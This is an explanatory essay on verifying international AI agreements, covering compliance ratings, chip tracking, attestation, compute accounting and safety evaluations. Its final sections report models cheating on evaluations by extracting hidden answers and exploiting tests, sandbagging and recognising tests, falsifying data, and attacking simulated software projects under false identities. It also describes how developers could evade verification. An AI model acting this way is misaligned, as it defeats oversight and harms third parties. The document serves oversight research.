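The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has 39 members, and nine regional bodies extend its rules to most of the world. In its audits, called mutual evaluations, experts from several governments assess another country.

Each evaluation gives a country 40 ratings for technical compliance, which show whether it has the laws, regulations and institutions that FATF recommends. Another 11 ratings, for effectiveness, show whether the country achieves results, such as prosecuting launderers and keeping criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. The country then reports its progress in correcting any weaknesses found.

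A country with poor results can face a further review and, potentially, a place on a public list. FATF reviews a country if, for example, it fails on 20 or more of the 40 technical ratings, or receives the lowest mark for six or more of the 11 outcomes. It can also review a country that refuses to let it publish the results promptly. The country then has to complete all or nearly all of an agreed action plan before monitoring ends. By 2022, FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions through this process, and more than 60 of them had made the necessary changes and left it. FATF doesn't impose trade bans itself, but a listed country can lose business.

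Trager and colleagues cite FATF's technical ratings as a sign that such a system can succeed. Compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But FATF (2022) published much lower ratings for effectiveness in the same report:

| Countries assessed | Satisfactory for laws and institutions | Satisfactory for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other members of the regional bodies | 73% | 14% |
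| All | 76% | 21% |

These figures are averages across the ratings of 120 jurisdictions, so they do not mean that 76% of countries satisfied all forty recommendations. A "satisfactory" rating also allows minor shortcomings in a country's laws and moderate ones in its results. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because FATF updated the technical ratings when countries fixed their laws but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations. The gap is so large that this probably does not explain all of it.

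FATF said that many countries took a "tick box" approach, passing laws and regulations without focusing on results. About half of the assessed jurisdictions had adequate laws on revealing who really owns a company, but only 9% were substantially effective at it. Only 10% had effective systems for supervising banks and other businesses. In a smaller sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished assessing their national risks within the year before the evaluators arrived.

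An IAIO could make the same mistake with the test for biological weapons. A country could pass a law requiring the test, hire a few officials and receive good marks, while those officials approved whatever developers sent them. Rating effectiveness separately would help, but evaluators would have less evidence than they do in finance. A financial regulator supervises many firms, so evaluators can look at a pattern of inspections and penalties. An AI regulator might have reviewed only three frontier models. If it approved all three, evaluators would struggle to tell whether it was lenient or the models were safe.

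### Keeping developers' secrets

The IAIO would protect secrets mainly by assessing governments rather than companies. American officials would examine American developers and Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones, so no foreign inspector would need to see model weights or training methods. Trager and colleagues describe the national agencies as a firewall. Leading AI countries could accept this much more easily than international inspections of their companies, but the IAIO would depend heavily on evidence from the government it was judging.

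Even writing standards can require access to secrets. If a developer discovered a much more efficient training method, the IAIO would have to learn about it to lower the compute threshold in time, but telling its staff could reveal the method to competitors and rival governments. The developer's government could give away less by reporting only how much more efficient training had become, but rivals would still learn that a better method existed.

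Under the proposal, the IAIO would handle intelligence as the IAEA does. After the Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider information from national intelligence services. It had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, let only a few people see the material, punished leaks and allowed governments to brief its director general privately. A country could also recommend an AI standard to the IAIO without explaining the discovery behind it, but other members might suspect that it had chosen the standard to hurt their companies. The proposal acknowledges that some governments would still refuse to share what they knew.

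### Who sits on the board

The IAIO's board would have to satisfy both countries that build frontier models and countries that only use them. The IAEA offers one model. It reserves board seats for the ten states most advanced in atomic energy, as judged by the outgoing board. A similar rule would ensure that the leading AI countries always had seats, though the countries holding them could change as others caught up. Weighting votes by economic size could also keep powerful countries involved.

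The permanent members of the UN Security Council all have nuclear weapons and share an interest in stopping other countries from getting them. Their interests differ more on AI, and some might use the proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) to learn about their rivals' capabilities. Trager and colleagues therefore leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership between governments and private groups.

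Reserved seats would also worsen the conflict of interest over certificates, because the countries with the most advanced developers would help decide whether their own regulators were good enough. The IAIO could bar a member from voting on its own case, but two leading countries might still protect each other, or each might threaten to fail the other. Both would be harder if a permanent staff made the technical findings before a case reached the board, especially if the IAIO published those findings.

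### Tracing AI inside a product

The import ban requires officials to know which AI systems went into a product. Forestry has a similar problem, because buyers often can't tell certified wood from other wood by looking at it. Under the Forest Stewardship Council's rules, certified wood passes only between certified businesses, so that nobody can mix in wood from elsewhere and sell it under the same label.

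An equivalent for AI would be fairly easy to apply to a chatbot subscription, because the seller usually knows whose model answers the questions. It would be harder to apply to an accounting program whose engineers wrote part of the code with help from an uncertified model, and harder still to a medicine if a laboratory used such a model to choose among candidate molecules years before the medicine went on sale. Neither the code nor the pill contains the model, so customs officers could not detect its use by examining them.

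Models that anyone can download are also hard to trace, because a company in a certified country could take one trained in an uncertified country, modify it and sell the result under its own name. Trager and colleagues note that techniques exist for marking digital files and recording where they came from, but these work best when everyone who handles a file cooperates. The EU's carbon border charge also depends on information about production abroad, but the importer is at least asking about emissions from a particular factory.

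The ban could therefore be limited to AI services and products that contain a model, which would make it easier to enforce. But a ban this narrow would put little pressure on a country that used uncertified AI mainly to design cars, medicines or machines for export. A broader ban would put much more trade at risk, but officials would have to trust many declarations they could not check.

### A lenient regulator with a certificate

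Perhaps the hardest case is a country that has good laws, a well-funded regulator and one developer that its government regards as a national champion. The regulator might accept a weak test from that developer while making smaller companies meet every requirement. The IAIO would see a country that mostly complied, and foreign buyers would see a valid certificate.

Even in a system as mature as aviation, a generally competent regulator can certify an unsafe product. The FAA was among the most experienced aviation regulators in the world, but it had left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and after the second, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. An assessment of the FAA's general competence would not have revealed the fault in one flight-control system.

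Foreign regulators could respond in that case because each could ground the aircraft in its own airspace. The IAIO plan allows something similar. Trager and colleagues say that countries with advanced AI industries could assess foreign regulators themselves, as the FAA does, or make market access depend on direct monitoring of foreign companies. They warn that this would apply one country's laws inside another, which would be controversial, and could make an IAIO certificate less valuable. A government could also use its own assessment as an excuse to shut out a competitor.

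The penalty is also a problem, because withdrawing a country's certificate over one developer would punish every company there that sells AI abroad, including those that followed the rules. The IAIO might hesitate to do so except after a very serious breach, and a regulator that knew this could be somewhat lenient without expecting to lose the certificate. A penalty that applied only to the developer's products would be more believable, but it would require a finding about the developer or its model, which the IAIO would normally leave to the regulator under suspicion.

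### Other designs for an international body

An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would not depend on national regulators. Its own staff would inspect AI developers and their facilities, and it would refer violations to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues object that this process is highly political and probably too slow for AI. They also note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that similarly exempted the leading AI countries would miss most of the companies that build frontier models.

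*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a more flexible body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would set standards and help governments adopt them, and it might monitor compliance itself or with industry groups. The paper did not settle on a penalty for breaches, and it listed persuading countries to take part among the main difficulties. The IAIO's trade bans address that problem. Trager co-wrote both proposals.

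*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres. The agency would begin by checking what companies publish against the rules and independent test results. Later it would try out cryptographic remote monitoring, and eventually its auditors would visit data centres to check for chip tampering, among other things. It would also promote access to AI, as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy, to give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

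A separate Secure Chips Agreement would penalize countries whose regulation the agency had not certified by barring them from importing advanced AI chips. Belfield argues that this is practical because so few companies make the chips and the equipment used to produce them. Many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

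Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have said that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of its training, which requires expensive chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity. His reply is good for the largest training runs but becomes weaker as better methods let developers train capable models with less computation. He accepts that large improvements of this kind would undermine the case for his plan. Denying chips to a country would also do little if it already had enough or could make its own. This sanction would be especially hard to use against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips that other countries want.

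The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in their 2025 review, would assign inspections to a network of national AI safety institutes. For models above a compute threshold, the institutes would oversee audits of the model itself, the developer's information security and its internal governance. If they found the risks unacceptable, they could order the developer to pause. This is a more direct remedy than a trade ban because it stops the dangerous project and leaves other companies alone. But the developer's home government would have to enforce the order, and it might be reluctant to if it thought a rival country would continue development.

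*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without catastrophic risks, while people keep access to current, safe applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and verify that its members complied. It would also outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

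Scher and colleagues consider verification essential because the parties would not trust one another, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. A breach by one of the two leading countries would be the hardest to punish, since neither could easily force the other to stop. The other country would most likely respond by resuming its own training, which would end the halt.

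## Checking which model was trained and which is running

A safety test is of little use if people end up using a different model from the one that passed. After a model passes the biological weapons test, its developer could train it further on virology papers before releasing it. The developer could also train a more dangerous model in secret.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's job into four questions:

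- Did the developer train and run its declared models in the way it said?
- Do those models meet the standard?
- Did the declared data centres also do undeclared work?
- Are there data centres that nobody declared?

An evaluation shows only whether a model meets the standard. A developer that wants to cheat will look for the check that is easiest to evade, so Baker and colleagues argue that the system is about as strong as its weakest check. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller projects would intrude on many more people, and small violations are hard to tell apart from measurement error.

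### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to track chips that needs no new technology. Governments declare the data centres that house AI chips, and operators list each chip in a register. Inspectors visit, count the chips and compare the identifiers of a random sample with the register. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits reveal whether anyone has moved chips in or out. Nuclear arms treaties set a precedent for such shared monitoring.

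The count limits how much computing a site can do, but it doesn't show which model the chips are training or running. Inspectors need to enter the building but don't need to see any code, so the main secrets at risk are the site's location, size and layout. Baker and colleagues consider these less sensitive than model weights, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

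Scher and Thiergart estimated that a chip register and inspections would take less than a year to set up. Chips already in use would be the hardest to register, because there are millions and nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips would be easier to track, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

Servers in known places could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. Timings from several servers narrow down the area.

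Location checks show roughly where a chip is without anyone entering the building. They work only if the key that the chip uses to sign its replies stays secret, because someone who copied the key could reply from another place. Scher and Thiergart expected the checks to take two to four years to develop, and they doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from a well-funded government.

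### Signed statements from chips

An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about what software or model it is running. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software. That software can calculate a hash of the model and sign it with the chip's key. The hash is a short string that changes completely if even one of the model's weights changes. If it matches the hash of the tested model, the verifier knows, without seeing the weights, that the chip is running the same model.

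A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties combine secret data in a program they have both approved. An inspector could put secret test questions to a secret model and learn only the score. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built versions of it or announced plans to. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

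Attestation would expose very little if the chips were secure, but the developer being checked usually controls the building and everything in it. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technology for Confidential Computing and related functions. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after sale, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

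Governments may also suspect that a rival's chip factory has built a hidden weakness into its chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. And unless chips record every job automatically, an operator can provide signed statements only for permitted work.

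### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier who doesn't trust the developer's chips can repeat some of the computation on other chips. Developers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training. The verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the verifier repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. For a model already in use, the verifier regenerates a random sample of its answers and compares them with the originals.

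*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a version by Yonadav Shavit in which software on the chips saves the checkpoints and sends hashes of them to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors later examine the logs of a sample of chips. The hashes prevent the developer from secretly rewriting its records once it knows which ones the inspectors want.

Re-running the declared work shows whether it produces the declared model or answers. But this requires the weights, code and training data, and, for a deployed model, users' questions. These are probably the most sensitive information a developer has. Under the proposals, the re-runs therefore take place in a data centre that both sides have secured, and only a short result may leave it.

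This is practical because the verifier needs to repeat only a fraction of the work. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours, which the operator reports in 7,200 records of 1,000 chip-hours each. To hide an undeclared workload, the operator has to file false records for the chip-hours it used. If *k* records are false and the verifier re-runs a random share *s* of all the records, the chance of catching at least one false record is about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

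| Undeclared workload | False records | Chance of catching it with 1% sampled | With 5% sampled | With 10% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chip-hours | 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 50,000 chip-hours | 50 | 40% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 700,000 chip-hours (about 10^24 operations) | 700 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Even a very small sample of the records would almost certainly expose a large secret training run, but tampering with a model after it has been tested is much easier to hide. On these chips, 5,000 chip-hours would be enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on another 32 billion tokens, probably more text than all the virology papers ever published. A verifier who sampled 5% of the records would miss this extra training about three times in four. If the operator repeated it every month for a year, the verifier would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

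Sampling 5% of the records would keep 500 trusted chips busy for the month. The figures also assume that re-running a false record always exposes it. If re-running exposed false records only half the time, the chance of catching the 50,000 chip-hour workload with a 5% sample would fall from 92% to 72%. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might forge records of training that never took place, and that researchers have done only limited tests of defences against such forgery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also classifies this kind of proof as needing further research and development.

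Honest records can also fail the check. If one honest record in 1,000 did not reproduce, checking a 5% sample would raise at least one false alarm in about 30% of months. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an ambiguous mismatch like this first with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, and only later with steps such as temporarily shutting down the computers or imposing a partial penalty.

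Some of these mismatches come from rounding. AI chips do many low-precision calculations at once, and small differences in how they do them can change the result slightly. The protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts small numerical differences, which prevents some false alarms. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that a dishonest operator could use unexplained rounding differences to hide changes to its software.

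The *Bit-Exact* paper concludes that a verifier can exactly reproduce the results of modern software for running models if the verifier knows the key factors that affect the calculation. Developers would then have much less excuse for mismatches in a deployed model's answers, though the finding does not cover training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a paper from November, still lists exact reproduction across different hardware as an open problem. For now, a verifier would probably do best to use the same type of chip as the developer.

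### Accounting for every chip-hour

A developer could describe its declared jobs truthfully but exaggerate how long they took, and use the extra time for secret work. Compute accounting is meant to prevent this by comparing the total computing a site could have done with the amount its declared jobs needed.

Suppose the same developer declares a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations and says its chips worked at 40% of their theoretical capacity. The run would have taken about 3.5 million chip-hours. If the chips actually worked at 50%, the run took only 2.8 million, and the developer had 700,000 chip-hours left over, enough for a secret run of more than 10^24 operations. This could happen even if every re-run of the declared work matched perfectly.

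The verifier could instead assume that all developers use their chips very efficiently, but then an honest developer with slower software could not account for all its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers improve their software, perhaps with compensation. They also propose measuring each chip's power use, although the relationship between power and the number of operations is complicated. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations might really involve 1.5 × 10^25.

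These sensors would reveal less than the developer's code does, but the developer would still have to let the verifier install them and would want to check that they were not spying devices. Another option is to record network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, studies how to hash and timestamp all the data that enters and leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the hashes, so the verifier would not need to keep a readable copy of the traffic.

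Scher and Thiergart also favour a physical limit that requires no access to code. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a much smaller group can answer text questions. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips and use cameras to check that nobody changes the cables.

Limiting connection speeds was expected to take less than a year. The limits would make a large training run inefficient, but the chips could still run an existing dangerous model. The limits could also interfere with legitimate image and video services, and they would become less useful if developers learned to train models over slower connections.

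### Matching the deployed model to the tested one

Once a model passes a test, the verifier can enter the hash of its weights in a register. The next step is to establish that the developer's customers are getting that model. Harack and colleagues propose a system that could do this without giving either side the other's secrets:

1. Hardware in the developer's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that tie the developer to the exact model, code and data it used without revealing them.
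2. The developer sends the original data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments, and then check it against the rules or run the verifier's secret tests.
4. Only the result leaves the neutral data centre.

The commitments could come from Confidential Computing features in the chips or from separate devices in the network. Using both would protect against a flaw in either. But the neutral data centre would hold extremely valuable secrets, so governments would have to trust its security almost as much as that of their own facilities.

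A matching hash proves that two sets of weights are identical, but a different hash does not show how much the model has changed. Even a harmless correction changes the hash, as does compressing the model to cut running costs. Developers could hardly update their models if every change required another full trial with novices, so a standard would have to specify which changes require a new test. It should also cover the filters and instructions around the model, because removing them can make the same weights much more dangerous to release.

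A simpler approach is to question the public service and compare its answers with those of the registered model. This exposes no secrets and needs only a customer's account. However, Baker and colleagues point out that it would miss models a company uses privately, and that a dishonest provider might recognise the inspector and answer with the registered model while giving other customers a different one.

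A developer could also attach a mathematical proof to each answer. But *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems take hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of parameters. The paper proposes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the calculation and then reveals a few randomly chosen parts. This takes much less computation, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof because it relies on statistical differences between models.

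### How ready the methods are

The three large reports recommend many of the same tools but differ on how soon those tools would work. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each tool would take to design and introduce if governments were as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but had low confidence in most of their figures.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
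|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | At least two years if new chips are necessary | Current chips probably not robust; better ones may require replacing millions | Existing features could spread quickly; new ones would take several years |
| Re-running sampled work | One to five years | Needs trusted computers and better defences against forged records | Needs a neutral data centre, perhaps within a few years |
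| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Two to five years for secure processors that monitor chips | Would fit existing chips, but technical problems remain | Perhaps only several months of focused work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Likely to be effective | Available soonest, but reliability unclear | Quick to set up, but less suitable as the main safeguard |

Baker and colleagues organise their methods into six layers: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so having several would provide backup. But they expect that developers could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

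Harack and colleagues reached a similar conclusion but were more optimistic about monitoring devices. They judged that rules on computing in data centres were not verifiable in 2025 but would be after five years of serious effort. Their estimate of several months applies to simple devices with a narrow purpose, and they acknowledged that the difficulty and cost of installing them at scale were unknown. Baker and colleagues' caution seems more convincing for a complete system, which might need a device for every chip and software to interpret all the readings. Researchers were still developing parts of that system in the 2026 papers on recording traffic and reproducing results.

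The reports also disagree about how small a data centre must be for inspectors to ignore it. Baker and colleagues focus on sites with thousands of chips and suggest that the cut-off could be much higher. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so those sites would need monitoring too. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that inspectors could safely exempt sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips. If small sites do need monitoring, an agreement would require many more inspectors and affect many more companies.

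### Data centres that nobody declared

Every method described so far requires the verifier to know where the chips are. Suppose the verifier has a 99% chance of catching a secret training run at a declared site but only a 20% chance of finding an undeclared site. A government determined to cheat would build an undeclared site, and better sampling at the declared ones would not stop it.

Satellite images can help find large construction projects, but they can't reliably distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Electricity use can't either. A site with about 1,000 H100 chips uses roughly one megawatt, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of data centres use at least that much. They therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards. Missing chips would be a warning even if nobody knew where they had gone, but tracking would be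 less useful against a country that had bought many chips before it began or could make its own in secret.

People who work on a hidden project may also report it. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Construction workers and chip suppliers might notice the project too. A whistleblower programme could offer rewards and give employees regular private meetings with inspectors. But a government could select loyal staff and watch them closely, and it would need fewer staff as AI systems took over more of the research.

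Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the suspected country's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But much of their evidence would have to stay secret, as it does at the IAEA. If the United States accused China of running a hidden data centre, or China accused the United States, other governments might have to decide whether to restrict trade based on evidence they could not examine.

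## Testing whether a model meets a safety standard

Once inspectors know which model a developer trained, they still have to find out how dangerous it is, mostly through evaluations. Testers judge compliance by choosing a threshold, getting the model to perform as well as it can, scoring the results and allowing for error, and honest testers can disagree at every step.

### From a score to a finding

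The standard for the biological weapons promise would set the threshold, such as the 10-point limit on how far novices with the model may outperform novices with a search engine. The testers then have to find the most the model can do, a process evaluators call elicitation. They may rewrite the instructions, let the model reason for longer, connect it to laboratory software, or use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. This work is slow and expensive, and a developer who wants a low score has little reason to do it well.

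Scoring needs rules for borderline cases. If the model gives a correct procedure with one step missing, two experts may grade the answer differently. Testers often use another AI model as the grader, which is cheaper but adds that model's mistakes to the result.

Some uncertainty remains even when a model gives no dangerous answers in a test. If a model answers dangerously in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Testers who see no dangerous answers in 500 runs can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. At a rate of 0.6%, a model that handled a million similar requests a day would give 6,000 dangerous answers daily.

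Passing a safety test means only that the testers found no danger. A failure is stronger evidence, because one working set of dangerous instructions proves that the model can produce them. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetric burden of proof among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

Events outside the planned tests can also change a safety assessment. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

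A result also applies only to the model and tools that the testers used. When METR judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, it relied partly on the absence of risky changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or opportunities to act. A later version might break those conditions. New tools might too, since a model that can't design a virus by itself may be able to with specialised biology software. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can remove a model's refusals. A certificate should therefore name the version, tools and safeguards it covers, and have an expiry date.

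### One model, three scores

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, shows how much a test result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need to do the task. Testers give the model software tasks of many lengths, fit a curve to its success rate, and find the length at which it crosses 50%.

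In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR had to decide what to do with these attempts, and each choice gave a different result:

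| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even an honest model would be hard to measure in this range, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

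If a treaty required a special licence for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would not need one under METR's usual rule, although the interval around its estimate reaches the limit. It would need one under either of the other rules. The choice of rule would also affect competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At more than 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

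A treaty body could choose the scoring rule in advance so that every laboratory would calculate the same number. That would settle many disputes, but the number could still be wrong. METR usually gives a model no credit for cheating, which is sensible when a high score is an achievement. In a safety test where a high score triggers a restriction, this rule would make a cheating model look safer and give its developer less reason to train the cheating out. Counting every cheat as a success would remove the incentive to leave the cheating in, but it would exaggerate the model's ability to do ordinary work.

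Tests should probably allow a third verdict, "inconclusive". The testers would then close the loopholes, add longer tasks and repeat the test, while the developer kept the model under restrictions for a fixed period. The developer of a harmless model might lose several weeks of sales. But a government would find it very hard to defend a trade sanction based on a measurement that could be 11 hours or 270 hours.

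METR used its own judgement to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is reasonable for expert advice, but a treaty body that reached a finding this way would be relying partly on evidence from the company it was examining.

The treaty body would also need a right to publish its findings. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers therefore should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

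METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious misbehaviour. If a future model visibly cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its cheating. A treaty body that only counted detected violations could wrongly conclude that such a model behaved better.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. This evaluation awareness may lead it to behave better than usual or to underperform deliberately (sandbagging). It may also behave worse because it treats nothing in the test as real.

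In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming on tests. The researchers trained OpenAI's models to reason about a set of principles against deception before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, across 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training. The o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

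But the models' written reasoning often showed that they had recognised they were being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested than when they were not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness had caused part of the improvement.

Newer models more often mention that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo had three days to test Astra before its release in September 2026. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not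 substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

A model might misbehave in 1% of runs when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of runs. If it recognises 95%, they will see it in only 0.05%, one-twentieth of the true rate. Testers can't tell from the model's written reasoning which case they are in, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

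In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can recognise tests when asked directly. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

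These scores probably exaggerate how often models notice a test unprompted, because being asked about tests prompts them to look for one. But a model could also hide its awareness by answering dishonestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. The real conversations came from public collections and may not resemble a company's traffic.

### What testers do about it

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to its last turn, and let Astra and Sol continue from there. Another AI model simulated the results of any commands they ran. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. When a judge model was given pairs of genuine and simulated records and had to pick the genuine one, it picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, fairly close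 to the 50% expected from guessing.

Even so, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that Astra's improvement did not come entirely from awareness it stated, but unstated awareness could still have contributed.

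Testers with access to a model's internals can weaken the patterns of activity that represent evaluation awareness and observe how its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other evaluations. The ordinary tests may therefore have made Opus look safer than it was. But thinking about tests may also help the model recognise misuse, in which case the researchers weakened a useful safeguard.

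Developers can also decline to rely on a compromised result. Anthropic withheld the full results of three scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime from its Claude Haiku 4.5 system card. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model had often recognised the scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. This was honest, but if a developer set aside an evaluation under a treaty, it would remain unclear whether the model complied.

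The UK government's AI Security Institute found misbehaviour that was harder to dismiss. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects outside the exercise, sometimes inventing false identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so the institute could not tell how often it would attack real projects. The institute noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

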